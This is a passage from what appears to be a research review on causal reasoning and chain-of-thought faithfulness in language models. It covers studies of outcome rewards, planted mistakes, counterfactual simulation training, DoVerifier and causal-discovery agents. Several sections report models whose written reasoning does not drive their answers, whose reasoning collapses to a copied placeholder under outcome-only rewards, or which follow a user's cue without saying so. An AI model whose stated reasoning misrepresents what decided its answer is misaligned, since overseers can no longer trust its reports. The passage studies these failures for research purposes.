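The ordinary group includes old and small models such as Llama 2 7B, so the first two averages are hard to compare. Three models with the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, make a fairer comparison. The ordinary and distilled versions each had the ideal structure on three of six tasks, while QwQ-32B had it on five. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves the structure and distillation does not.

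The classification depends on whether each drop is statistically significant, so it is sensitive to the number of questions. Random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic questions, by a relative 7.1%, which counts as no effect. But a hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on 500 9-digit addition questions by 1.8%, which counts as an effect.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, and the number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one to four out of six. But the average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The number of tasks rose because the effect of the hints became insignificant on three more of them. On one of these, the effect only fell from 3.1% to 1.9%.

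The results were different when reinforcement learning started from the base model, before any instruction tuning. The published figures imply that the average effect of the reasoning rose from 41% to 65%, mostly because of addition, while that of the hints fell from 56% to 15%. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a weak link between reasoning and answer.

### Rewarding only the final answer

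Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, are more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. They use two measures. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) shows how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes as it writes:

CIR = (1/N) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability of the final answer if the model has to answer after k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model scores 0 if it gives its final answer a probability of 1 before it writes anything. With base-2 logarithms, it scores 0.5 if that probability is 0 for the first half of the reasoning and 1 from then on.

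Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the steps are clear enough for someone else to follow. A second model, GPT-4o mini, reads the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. In the patient example, a reader could tell whether treatment helps from reasoning that arrives at 65% recovery with treatment and 50% without, but not from reasoning that only proposes to adjust for severity and compare the results.

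Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 types of puzzles and problems, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance decreased for 19 types and sufficiency for 17. Types with larger gains in accuracy tended to have larger gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57), but the correlation with gains in causal importance was not significant (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

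One reason is that the model did not need the reasoning for many of the tasks. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer immediately as when they trained it with reasoning, averaging 5 points higher. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it scored 18 points higher when trained with reasoning. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's entire reasoning about a number puzzle at the end of training was "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

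On the hardest problems in MATH, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Yu and colleagues also found two remedies for tasks on which the reasoning had become empty. The first was a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. On eight such tasks, fine-tuning on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65 by the end of training, and accuracy rose too. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same.

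### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies by Fu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, and neither found that the model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning overall. Fu and colleagues found better structures in this model because it resisted hints, which Yu and colleagues did not test. A model can learn to ignore a user's wrong suggestion without relying more on its own reasoning steps.

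The tasks also differ. Fu and colleagues used mathematics and logic, while many of the tasks on which Yu and colleagues saw the reasoning deteriorate involve manipulating grids, matrices or bits.

The two ways of changing the reasoning also measure slightly different things. Cutting it short tests whether the model needs the steps, while replacing it tests whether the steps can influence the model. If a model can answer a question without reasoning steps but still follows any that are in its earlier text, truncation will have no effect and random steps will greatly reduce its accuracy. Running both tests on the same trained models and tasks would show how often this happens.

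Neither study trained models on causal questions. But when Lu and colleagues did so with reinforcement learning, their 3-billion-parameter model stopped calculating, which resembles the collapse that Yu and colleagues describe. The high scores of the models trained on CauGym do not show whether their answers depend on the written derivations.

### UniCo and the planted mistake

Dai and colleagues report that training on UniCo's causal questions makes reasoning more faithful even outside causal problems. They used a test by Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, which plants a flawed argument at the start of the model's own reasoning. The argument leads to a particular wrong answer, and the model continues from there. A response counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

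1. Without the planted argument, the model's reasoning and answer agree.
2. With the planted argument, each part of the response agrees with the part before it or explains what was wrong with it.
3. The model's reasoning or its answer has changed compared with the original response.

The table shows the percentage of faithful responses for Qwen3-4B, and how often it failed the second condition.

| Questions | Faithful, before → after training | Inconsistent after the planted argument, before → after |
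|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 → 94.6 | 64.1 → 3.0 |
| Legal | 75.0 → 87.1 | 20.3 → 8.9 |
| Tables | 77.0 → 92.3 | 15.9 → 4.2 |

Nearly all of the gain on medical questions comes from the second condition. How to interpret this result depends on how the model responds to the planted mistake.

| Response to the planted mistake | Score |
|---|---|
| Accepts it and gives the wrong answer | faithful |
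| Accepts it in the reasoning, then openly corrects it in the answer | faithful |
| Accepts it in the reasoning, then returns to the original answer without comment | unfaithful |
| Points it out at once and keeps the original reasoning and answer | unfaithful |

Most people would want a medical adviser to behave as in the last row, but that behaviour fails the third condition because nothing has changed. After training, only 2.3% of the medical responses failed that condition, so the model rarely rejected the planted argument from the start. One would expect a score of 94.6% from a model that follows almost any argument placed in its reasoning. Dai and colleagues could have checked this by reporting how often the final answers were correct after the insertion.

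Response length may also matter. When Han and colleagues tested the related Qwen3-8B on the medical questions, its responses averaged 306 tokens normally and 40 after the planted argument. A response that short leaves little room to explain a change of answer. UniCo trains on long written solutions, which could make the trained model's responses more coherent even if the solutions' causal content contributes nothing.

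The same scoring makes another of Han and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues attribute this to rewards that ignore whether the reasoning is coherent. Such rewards favour a model that gets back to the right answer, whether or not it says where the earlier argument went wrong, so part of the drop may come from models becoming harder to mislead.

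### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Instead of removing the direct arrow from question to answer, one can train the model to report it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed question. In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. Training works as follows:

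1. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. The simulator reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, with up to ten attempts.
4. The model trains towards the reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from the reasoning that did not.

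In one example, a woman ate a donut her husband was saving and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and argued that eating the donut was minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still answered no.

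SNLI is a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the SNLI cases in which a cue had changed the answer, and after training it detected 87%. It raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts score the simulator by the geometric mean of its detection rate and the share of unaffected cases it correctly identifies. On their four main datasets, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points.

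The models still followed the cues, so their answers were not necessarily better when they were more faithful. The gain also depended on the kind of cue. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% when the cue favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% when the cue counted against one.

A second version of the training targets something closer to causal consistency. A language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or substituting different entities, and the simulator has to predict the answer from the original reasoning. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved as much when it saw only the model's answers, so the gain there did not come from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these questions, nor did training on these questions help with cues. Learning to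 report one kind of influence evidently does not give a model a general ability to explain how its answers would change.

### Checking whether the derivation is valid

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to check whether a causal derivation is right, which none of these tests does. Given a causal graph, the expression a model wrote and the expression in the answer key, it searches for valid steps that turn one expression into the other. The steps are the ordinary rules of probability and the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which state when one may add or drop an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or add or drop an intervention.

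For the patients, the program would accept that

P(R | do(T), S) = P(R | T, S)

because once we know the severity, no backdoor path connects treatment and recovery. It would not accept P(R | do(T)) = P(R | T), whose two sides are 65% and 50% for treated patients. A grader that compares text would mark both equations as mismatches.

He et al. used three methods to grade the expressions that four small models wrote for CLadder questions. The table shows the percentage of expressions that each method accepted as correct.

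| Model | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Text matching rejected more than a third of Mistral's expressions, although they were correct. GPT-4o was also unreliable. It accepted 22 points fewer of the instruction-tuned Llama's expressions than text matching did, so it must have rejected many that were identical to the answer key.

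A derivation is valid only for the graph it uses, and DoVerifier can use a graph that the language model supplied, so someone has to check the graph as well. If a model leaves out the arrow from severity to treatment, nothing in its graph confounds the treatment. P(R | do(T)) then equals P(R | T), and DoVerifier would accept the comparison that makes the treatment look harmful. The text-matching problem may also matter less for newer models, since He and colleagues note that some frontier models are already close to perfect on CLadder.

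He and colleagues also gave the models automatic feedback on likely mistakes, such as conditioning on a mediator, and asked them to try again. Accuracy rose from 73% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94% to 99% for Mistral. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come simply from asking the models twice.

### What faithful reasoning would say about structural inference

If a derivation is valid for the right graph and the answer depends on it, the model has worked out the answer from the graph's structure, at least for that question. Dependence alone is weaker evidence, because a model could write out the two-number rule that Clarke and colleagues found for CLadder, follow it exactly and pass every test of faithfulness without accounting for any confounder.

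A model may also have used structural inference even if its answer does not depend on its written reasoning. It may have done a short calculation before it began to write, then accurately described the method it had used. This is less likely for calculations with many variables, because the models that Lu and colleagues trained to answer immediately did badly on them.

A more specific change to the reasoning could test validity and dependence together. In the patient example, a researcher could change the share of severe cases in the written steps from 50% to 80% and have the model continue from there. A model that uses the backdoor formula should then give 50% recovery if everyone receives the treatment and 32% if nobody does. A model whose answers were fixed before the edit would still give 65% and 50%, and a model that detects the edit should flag the contradiction with the question. The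 control would be to reword the same step without changing the number.

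## Is the causal ability missing, or present and not used?

When a language model gets a causal question wrong, it may lack the ability to answer it, or it may have the ability and fail to use it. A better prompt or a less distracting question may be enough to get the model to use an ability it has, but a missing ability has to come from further training or from something outside the model, such as an experiment or a separate program.

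### Different causal graphs, same observations

The case that the ability is missing starts from a limit on what anyone can learn from observation alone, which is that quite different causal models can fit the same data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per head.

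Take a simplified version with 100 countries. Forty are high on both chocolate and prizes, 40 are low on both, 10 are high only on chocolate and 10 only on prizes. Each of these three models produces exactly those figures:

| Causal graph | Rule | Countries high on prizes if all ate a lot of chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate → prizes | Half the countries eat a lot of chocolate, and prizes match chocolate in 80% of cases | 80% |
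| Prizes → chocolate | Half the countries win many prizes, and chocolate matches prizes in 80% of cases | 50% |
| Chocolate ← wealth → prizes | Half the countries are rich, chocolate always matches wealth, and prizes match wealth in 80% of cases | 50% |

The graphs are observationally equivalent for chocolate and prizes, so collecting the same data from more countries would not help distinguish them. An experiment that changed chocolate consumption would show whether the first graph is right, but telling the other two apart would take an experiment on prizes or data about wealth.

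*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the description needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables. So, at least in these worst cases, a language model could learn to predict observations without learning what would happen under an intervention.

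### The causal parrots argument

Language models nevertheless answer many causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways to learn that temperature falls with altitude. One can measure both in many places and infer the relation, or read about it in an encyclopedia. Language models learn in the second way, from text that states what causes what, so a model that has only learned which statements go together can still give correct causal answers.

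Zečević and colleagues formalize this with a "meta" causal model, whose variables contain facts about another causal model. For example, one variable could hold the whole graph chocolate ← wealth → prizes. Anyone who observes its value learns that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, and therefore that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates. So an association in the text is enough to answer an interventional question about the world.

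Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models give correct causal answers only when the training text contained the relevant fact and repeating it minimised the training error. Fine-tuning would not change this, because the model would repeat causal facts from the fine-tuning data. Proving the conjecture would require finding what generated the causal facts in the training text and showing that those facts were the best answers for the training objective. Zečević and colleagues consider such a proof close to infeasible.

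Their experiments give the conjecture mixed support. They asked 20 questions like "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" The older models GPT-3, Luminous and OPT answered between 20% and 50% correctly. Worked examples raised GPT-3's score to 100%, but always answering yes would have scored 75%.

GPT-4's results fit the conjecture less well. Without worked examples, it correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Its training text almost certainly contained no causal facts about Quabs, so it must have applied a general rule about causal chains. If that rule counts as another fact learned from text, the conjecture no longer distinguishes reciting from reasoning.

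### Text also records experiments

The limit on learning from observation applies to data in which nobody intervened. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that much of the text on the internet records interventions. Scientific articles and accounts of debugging describe what people changed, what happened next and why. A model that reads these accounts still receives the results of interventions, even though it did not carry them out.

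Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from such records how to investigate new causal relations. They trained it to imitate an expert who worked with five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn, noted the effects, and then chose the action that would raise a target variable the most. D never affected E in the training examples, but it strongly influenced E in the test. The network detected this influence through its own experiments and came close to the best possible score. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlations.

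A similar test used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each round of a game, either colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of these features mattered. Chinchilla could still discover that the third mattered, as long as the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

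In both experiments, the causal graphs were small, there were few possible interventions, and the learner had to be able to intervene during the test. It had learned how to discover causal relations by intervening, which doesn't help when it must immediately answer a question about a relation that no text describes.

Counterfactual reasoning can also emerge from training on sequences. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that language models can infer counterfactuals from examples in the prompt in a controlled setting. Their success depended on varied training data, the attention mechanism and the number of layers.

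### A proof about nearly identical texts

Roy and Parbhoo argue that the usual ways of teaching a model cannot give it the ability to tell similar graphs apart. Their theorem, the inequality given earlier for fine-tuning on Corr2Cause, also covers preference optimisation and in-context learning, where the model learns from examples in the prompt. The bound tightens as graphs grow. A description of d variables contains on the order of d² statements, while the part that differs between two texts with opposite verdicts stays about the same length. The difference between their representations, δ, therefore shrinks like 1/d², and the largest possible difference in scores shrinks like 1/d. Keeping the scores a fixed distance apart would require weights that grow in proportion to d, but the proof assumes that the weights are bounded.

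As the number of variables grows from 6 to 24, the largest possible difference falls to a quarter of its earlier value. The decline is gradual, and the theorem does not give a number of variables at which training stops working.

The proof isn't specific to causation, so it would apply equally to a long contract in which a single "not" decides who has to pay. Language models often handle such texts correctly, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must be too strict for them. The most likely one is the assumption, noted earlier, that training hardly changes the representations. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that changing the representations might remove the obstacle.

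Another problem is that the paper's main illustration treats the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ as requiring opposite verdicts. Like the chocolate graphs, these two are observationally equivalent, so they call for the same verdict under Corr2Cause's rules, and a model doesn't have to tell them apart.

The assumptions fit models that reason at length even less well. The proof assumes that two lines of reasoning differ only in their final step, but a model working through the PC algorithm writes down many intermediate results, such as which variables have a line between them, so its texts for two different problems differ in many places. The theorem also does not cover reinforcement learning. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's score of 83.83 for o3-mini suggests that careful reasoning can overcome the supposed obstacle, although only on graphs with up to six variables.

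When a question states the causal graph, as in CLadder or CauGym, the model doesn't have to infer it from correlations, so the paper's argument about causal discovery doesn't apply. The inequality could still apply, because reversing one arrow in a long description also changes only a few words. But supervised fine-tuning raised several small models above 90% on CLadder, whose graphs are small.

### What the agent's scores show

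Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is the agent described earlier, which scores 93.2 on Corr2Cause. In it, a separate program uses GLM-5.1's answers to choose between candidate graphs. The agent's interventions are only questions to the same unchanged model, so it runs no experiments and gets no new data.

The agent comes with a guarantee on the number of questions it needs, where n is the number of candidate graphs and η is the share of wrong answers:

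rounds = ⌈log n / log((1 − η)/η)⌉

The experiments used eight candidate graphs and 10% wrong answers, for which the formula gives one round. But one yes/no answer can only split eight graphs into two groups, so identifying one graph takes at least three answers. Most models needed 8 to 12 rounds.

The extended version of Corr2Cause has graphs of 7 to 24 variables. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

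| Method | 7–10 variables | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, supervised fine-tuning | 69.7 | 58.2 | 45.8 | 35.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large, preference optimisation | 73.0 | 63.4 | 52.7 | 42.9 |
| Agent with GLM-5.1 | 91.4 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 79.8 |

GLM-5.1 averaged 62.4% when asked directly. The trained models may have declined for a simpler reason, which is that they learned how often claims are valid at each graph size. In the dataset as a whole, 16% of the claims about seven variables are valid, and the share rises to 46% for graphs with 18 or more. A model that had learned these frequencies would accept more claims about large graphs, and each acceptance would be an error because every claim in this test is invalid. The agent never trained on the data, so it could not have learned the pattern.

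If the gain on Corr2Cause is real, it is evidence that some of the ability was already present. Even LLaMA-7B, an old and small model, went from 26.8 to 72.6 without further training. A separate program combined the model's answers to the individual questions, but those answers had to be good enough for the combination to work.

### When observations drown out interventions

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested directly whether a prompt can keep a model from using a causal ability it has. Xun trained small models from scratch on artificial worlds with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, a hidden confounder makes X and Y correlate negatively, even though raising X raises Y. Each prompt lists a few records from one world and asks what Y would be if X were set to a given value. The model's answers for a world count as right if they rise clearly with X, flat if they hardly change,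 and reversed if they fall.

Three models with 25.7 million parameters were trained only on interventional questions, but their prompts contained different records. The table shows their results in the same 50 worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

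These models were trained separately, so the one with mixed records may never have learned to use the interventional ones. To check, Xun removed the observations from that model's prompts without retraining it. It then got 7 of 9 worlds right, and the average slope of its answers rose from −9% to 56% of the true slope. Doubling the interventional records while leaving the observations in place did not help; the model got 4 of 8 worlds right.

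The same model's accuracy fell as the number of observational records grew. In 37 worlds, it was right 31 times with one record, 22 with two and 17 with four. The values in the records mattered more than the presence of the records. In another comparison, the model was right in 16 of 33 worlds with four real records, and in 25 when Xun replaced all their values with zeros. Xun also copied the model's internal activity at the positions of the zeroed records into a run with the real ones, which almost completely restored the slope.

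However, X had a positive effect in all of these worlds, in both training and testing, so a model that always answered "Y rises" would have been right in all 50. Xun then tested the models on causal systems from CLadder, including 27 where the effect was negative. The interventions-only model got the direction wrong in 24 of these and the mixed-records model in 25, so both had learned to expect a positive effect. Erasing the observations may have restored this expectation rather than an ability to read the interventional records.

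Xun retrained both models on worlds where the effect could go in either direction. The interventions-only model learned to identify the direction, and its slope averaged 74% of the true one. The mixed-records model's slope stayed flat, at −6% of the true one. Removing the observations from the mixed-records model's prompts would show whether they were suppressing anything it had learned.

The result is also weaker at a larger scale. With 0.93 billion parameters, the interventions-only model was right in just 14 of 50 worlds (28%) and flat in 33. The mixed-records model was right in 12 of the 44 worlds where its answers were readable (27%). Observations therefore no longer made correct answers rarer, but they did make reversals more common (32% with observations, 6% without). Xun has not established whether the training budget or the training recipe caused the general decline.

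Nobody has shown that the same competition occurs in large models trained on ordinary text. The patient example would be a simple way to test for it. One prompt would report a randomised trial in which treatment raised recovery from 50% to 65%. Another would report the same trial and add the hospital's records, where treated patients recovered less often. If a model recommended the treatment only after the first prompt, the records would have stopped it from drawing a conclusion it was able to draw.

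### Answering an intervention with an association

A model that advised against the treatment because of the hospital's records would be using an association to answer an interventional question. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call this error "rung collapse" and measured it on 1,360 scenarios in which an association seems to support a false causal claim. They then challenged the models' wrong answers, either by asking "Are you sure?" or by naming a causal problem, such as an overlooked confounder.

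| Model | Errors | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after causal critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |

A model that corrects itself after a three-word challenge may already have had the causal ability, or it may only have become more sceptical. *CausalT5k* (2026), which describes the scenarios, reports that the correct answer is negative in every one. Every error is therefore an acceptance of a false claim, and any challenge that makes a model more sceptical will appear to correct it. Scenarios with true causal claims would show whether the challenge improved the models' judgment or just made them answer "no" more often.

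The critiques in the table also had an unfair advantage, because Chang and Geng based them on the benchmark's explanations and told the models that they had been wrong. In a separate test, a second model wrote the critique from GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning alone. This corrected 55.9% of the errors, compared with 34.5% for a critique without causal terms. Causal terms did not clearly help GPT-5.2. In a larger comparison, a causal critique corrected 69.9% of its errors and an equally long non-causal one corrected 74.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the set-up, since asking GPT-4 Turbo "Are you sure?" corrected 5.2%, 31.4% and 52.9% of its errors in three experiments.

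Chang and Geng also prove that rewarding outcomes cannot teach a model to tell a direct effect of X on Y from hidden confounding if the reward depends only on the observed values of X and Y. In a simulation where X had no effect on Y, a learner rewarded this way ended up assigning a 99% probability to an effect, while one that also kept records of interventions assigned 1%.

The proof does not apply to reinforcement learning on CauGym, where the reward depends on giving the correct interventional answer. A model that ignores a confounder loses the reward whenever adjusting for it would change the answer. But adjusting earns no extra reward on the questions that Dai and colleagues call causally naive, because comparing the observed rates already gives the right answer.

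### Agents that choose their own experiments

Models can overcome the limit on learning from observation by running the right experiments. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, whose output had dropped. Each agent could run 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls would repair it. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so agents could not rely on prior knowledge of greenhouses. To succeed, an agent had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct causal explanation.

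The table shows the percentage of 54 worlds in which an agent reached each stage during its first run. A "true control" is one that acts on the cause of the problem.

| Model | Tested a true control separately | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
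| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

When an agent had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. The agents could therefore act on decisive evidence, but they mostly failed to produce it. The GPT-6 models usually found a control that mattered but often missed the right dose or a second control. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

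Chen and colleagues also asked questions that named the comparison to make, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on these with at least one version of the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% with a version that planned and analysed in separate stages, yet it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, which repaired the most systems, scored 62% with the same version. Answering a well-defined causal question and working out what to ask appear to be different skills.

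Some of the failures have little to do with causation. The agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When they were given the full history, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not improve. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix in about 51% of the worlds, close to the best agent's 53%. Chen and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

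Language models also do worse than a simple method at recovering a whole causal graph. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), which allows a limited number of interventions, the best language model had an F1 score of 31.7% for identifying the arrows and their directions. The PC algorithm combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, and a random baseline scored 23.6%. The language models drew too many arrows, while the PC algorithm drew too few.

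### Which remedies should work?

The two explanations make different predictions about the remedies that researchers have tried.

| Remedy | If the ability is missing | If it is present but unused |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder to think about causes | Little or no gain | A large gain |
| Removing distracting evidence | Little or no gain | A large gain |
| Explaining a method in the prompt | A gain only if the model can carry out each step | A gain, but a short hint should do nearly as well |
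| Reinforcement learning | Little gain, because correct solutions are too rare to reward | A gain that carries over to new questions |
| Training on worked solutions | A gain, mainly on what the solutions cover | A quick gain from few examples |
| Results of real experiments | Necessary when the question does not determine the graph | Helpful only if the model knows what to test |

In Okumura's business scenarios, a one-sentence reminder about causal relationships led most of the incautious models to name a specific problem. Models therefore seem to have the ability to recognise a possible confounder but often don't use it. This ability is modest, because naming a confounder does not require calculating its effect.

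The models that Lu and colleagues tested seem more likely to lack the ability to calculate counterfactuals than to have it and not use it, since neither an explanation of the twin network nor reinforcement learning helped them much. On interventions, reinforcement learning greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter model, which already got half the answers right. The 3-billion-parameter model, which seldom calculated correctly, learned to guess instead.

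A gain from training on worked solutions is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a new method or learned when to use one it already had. The amount of training needed and whether the gain transfers can help distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues needed only 64 solutions to restore useful reasoning on puzzles where the model's reasoning had become empty, and so few are unlikely to teach a method from nothing. Hüyük and colleagues' models improved on the outcomes they were trained on but not reliably on new ones, which would be expected if training had supplied something specific that they lacked.
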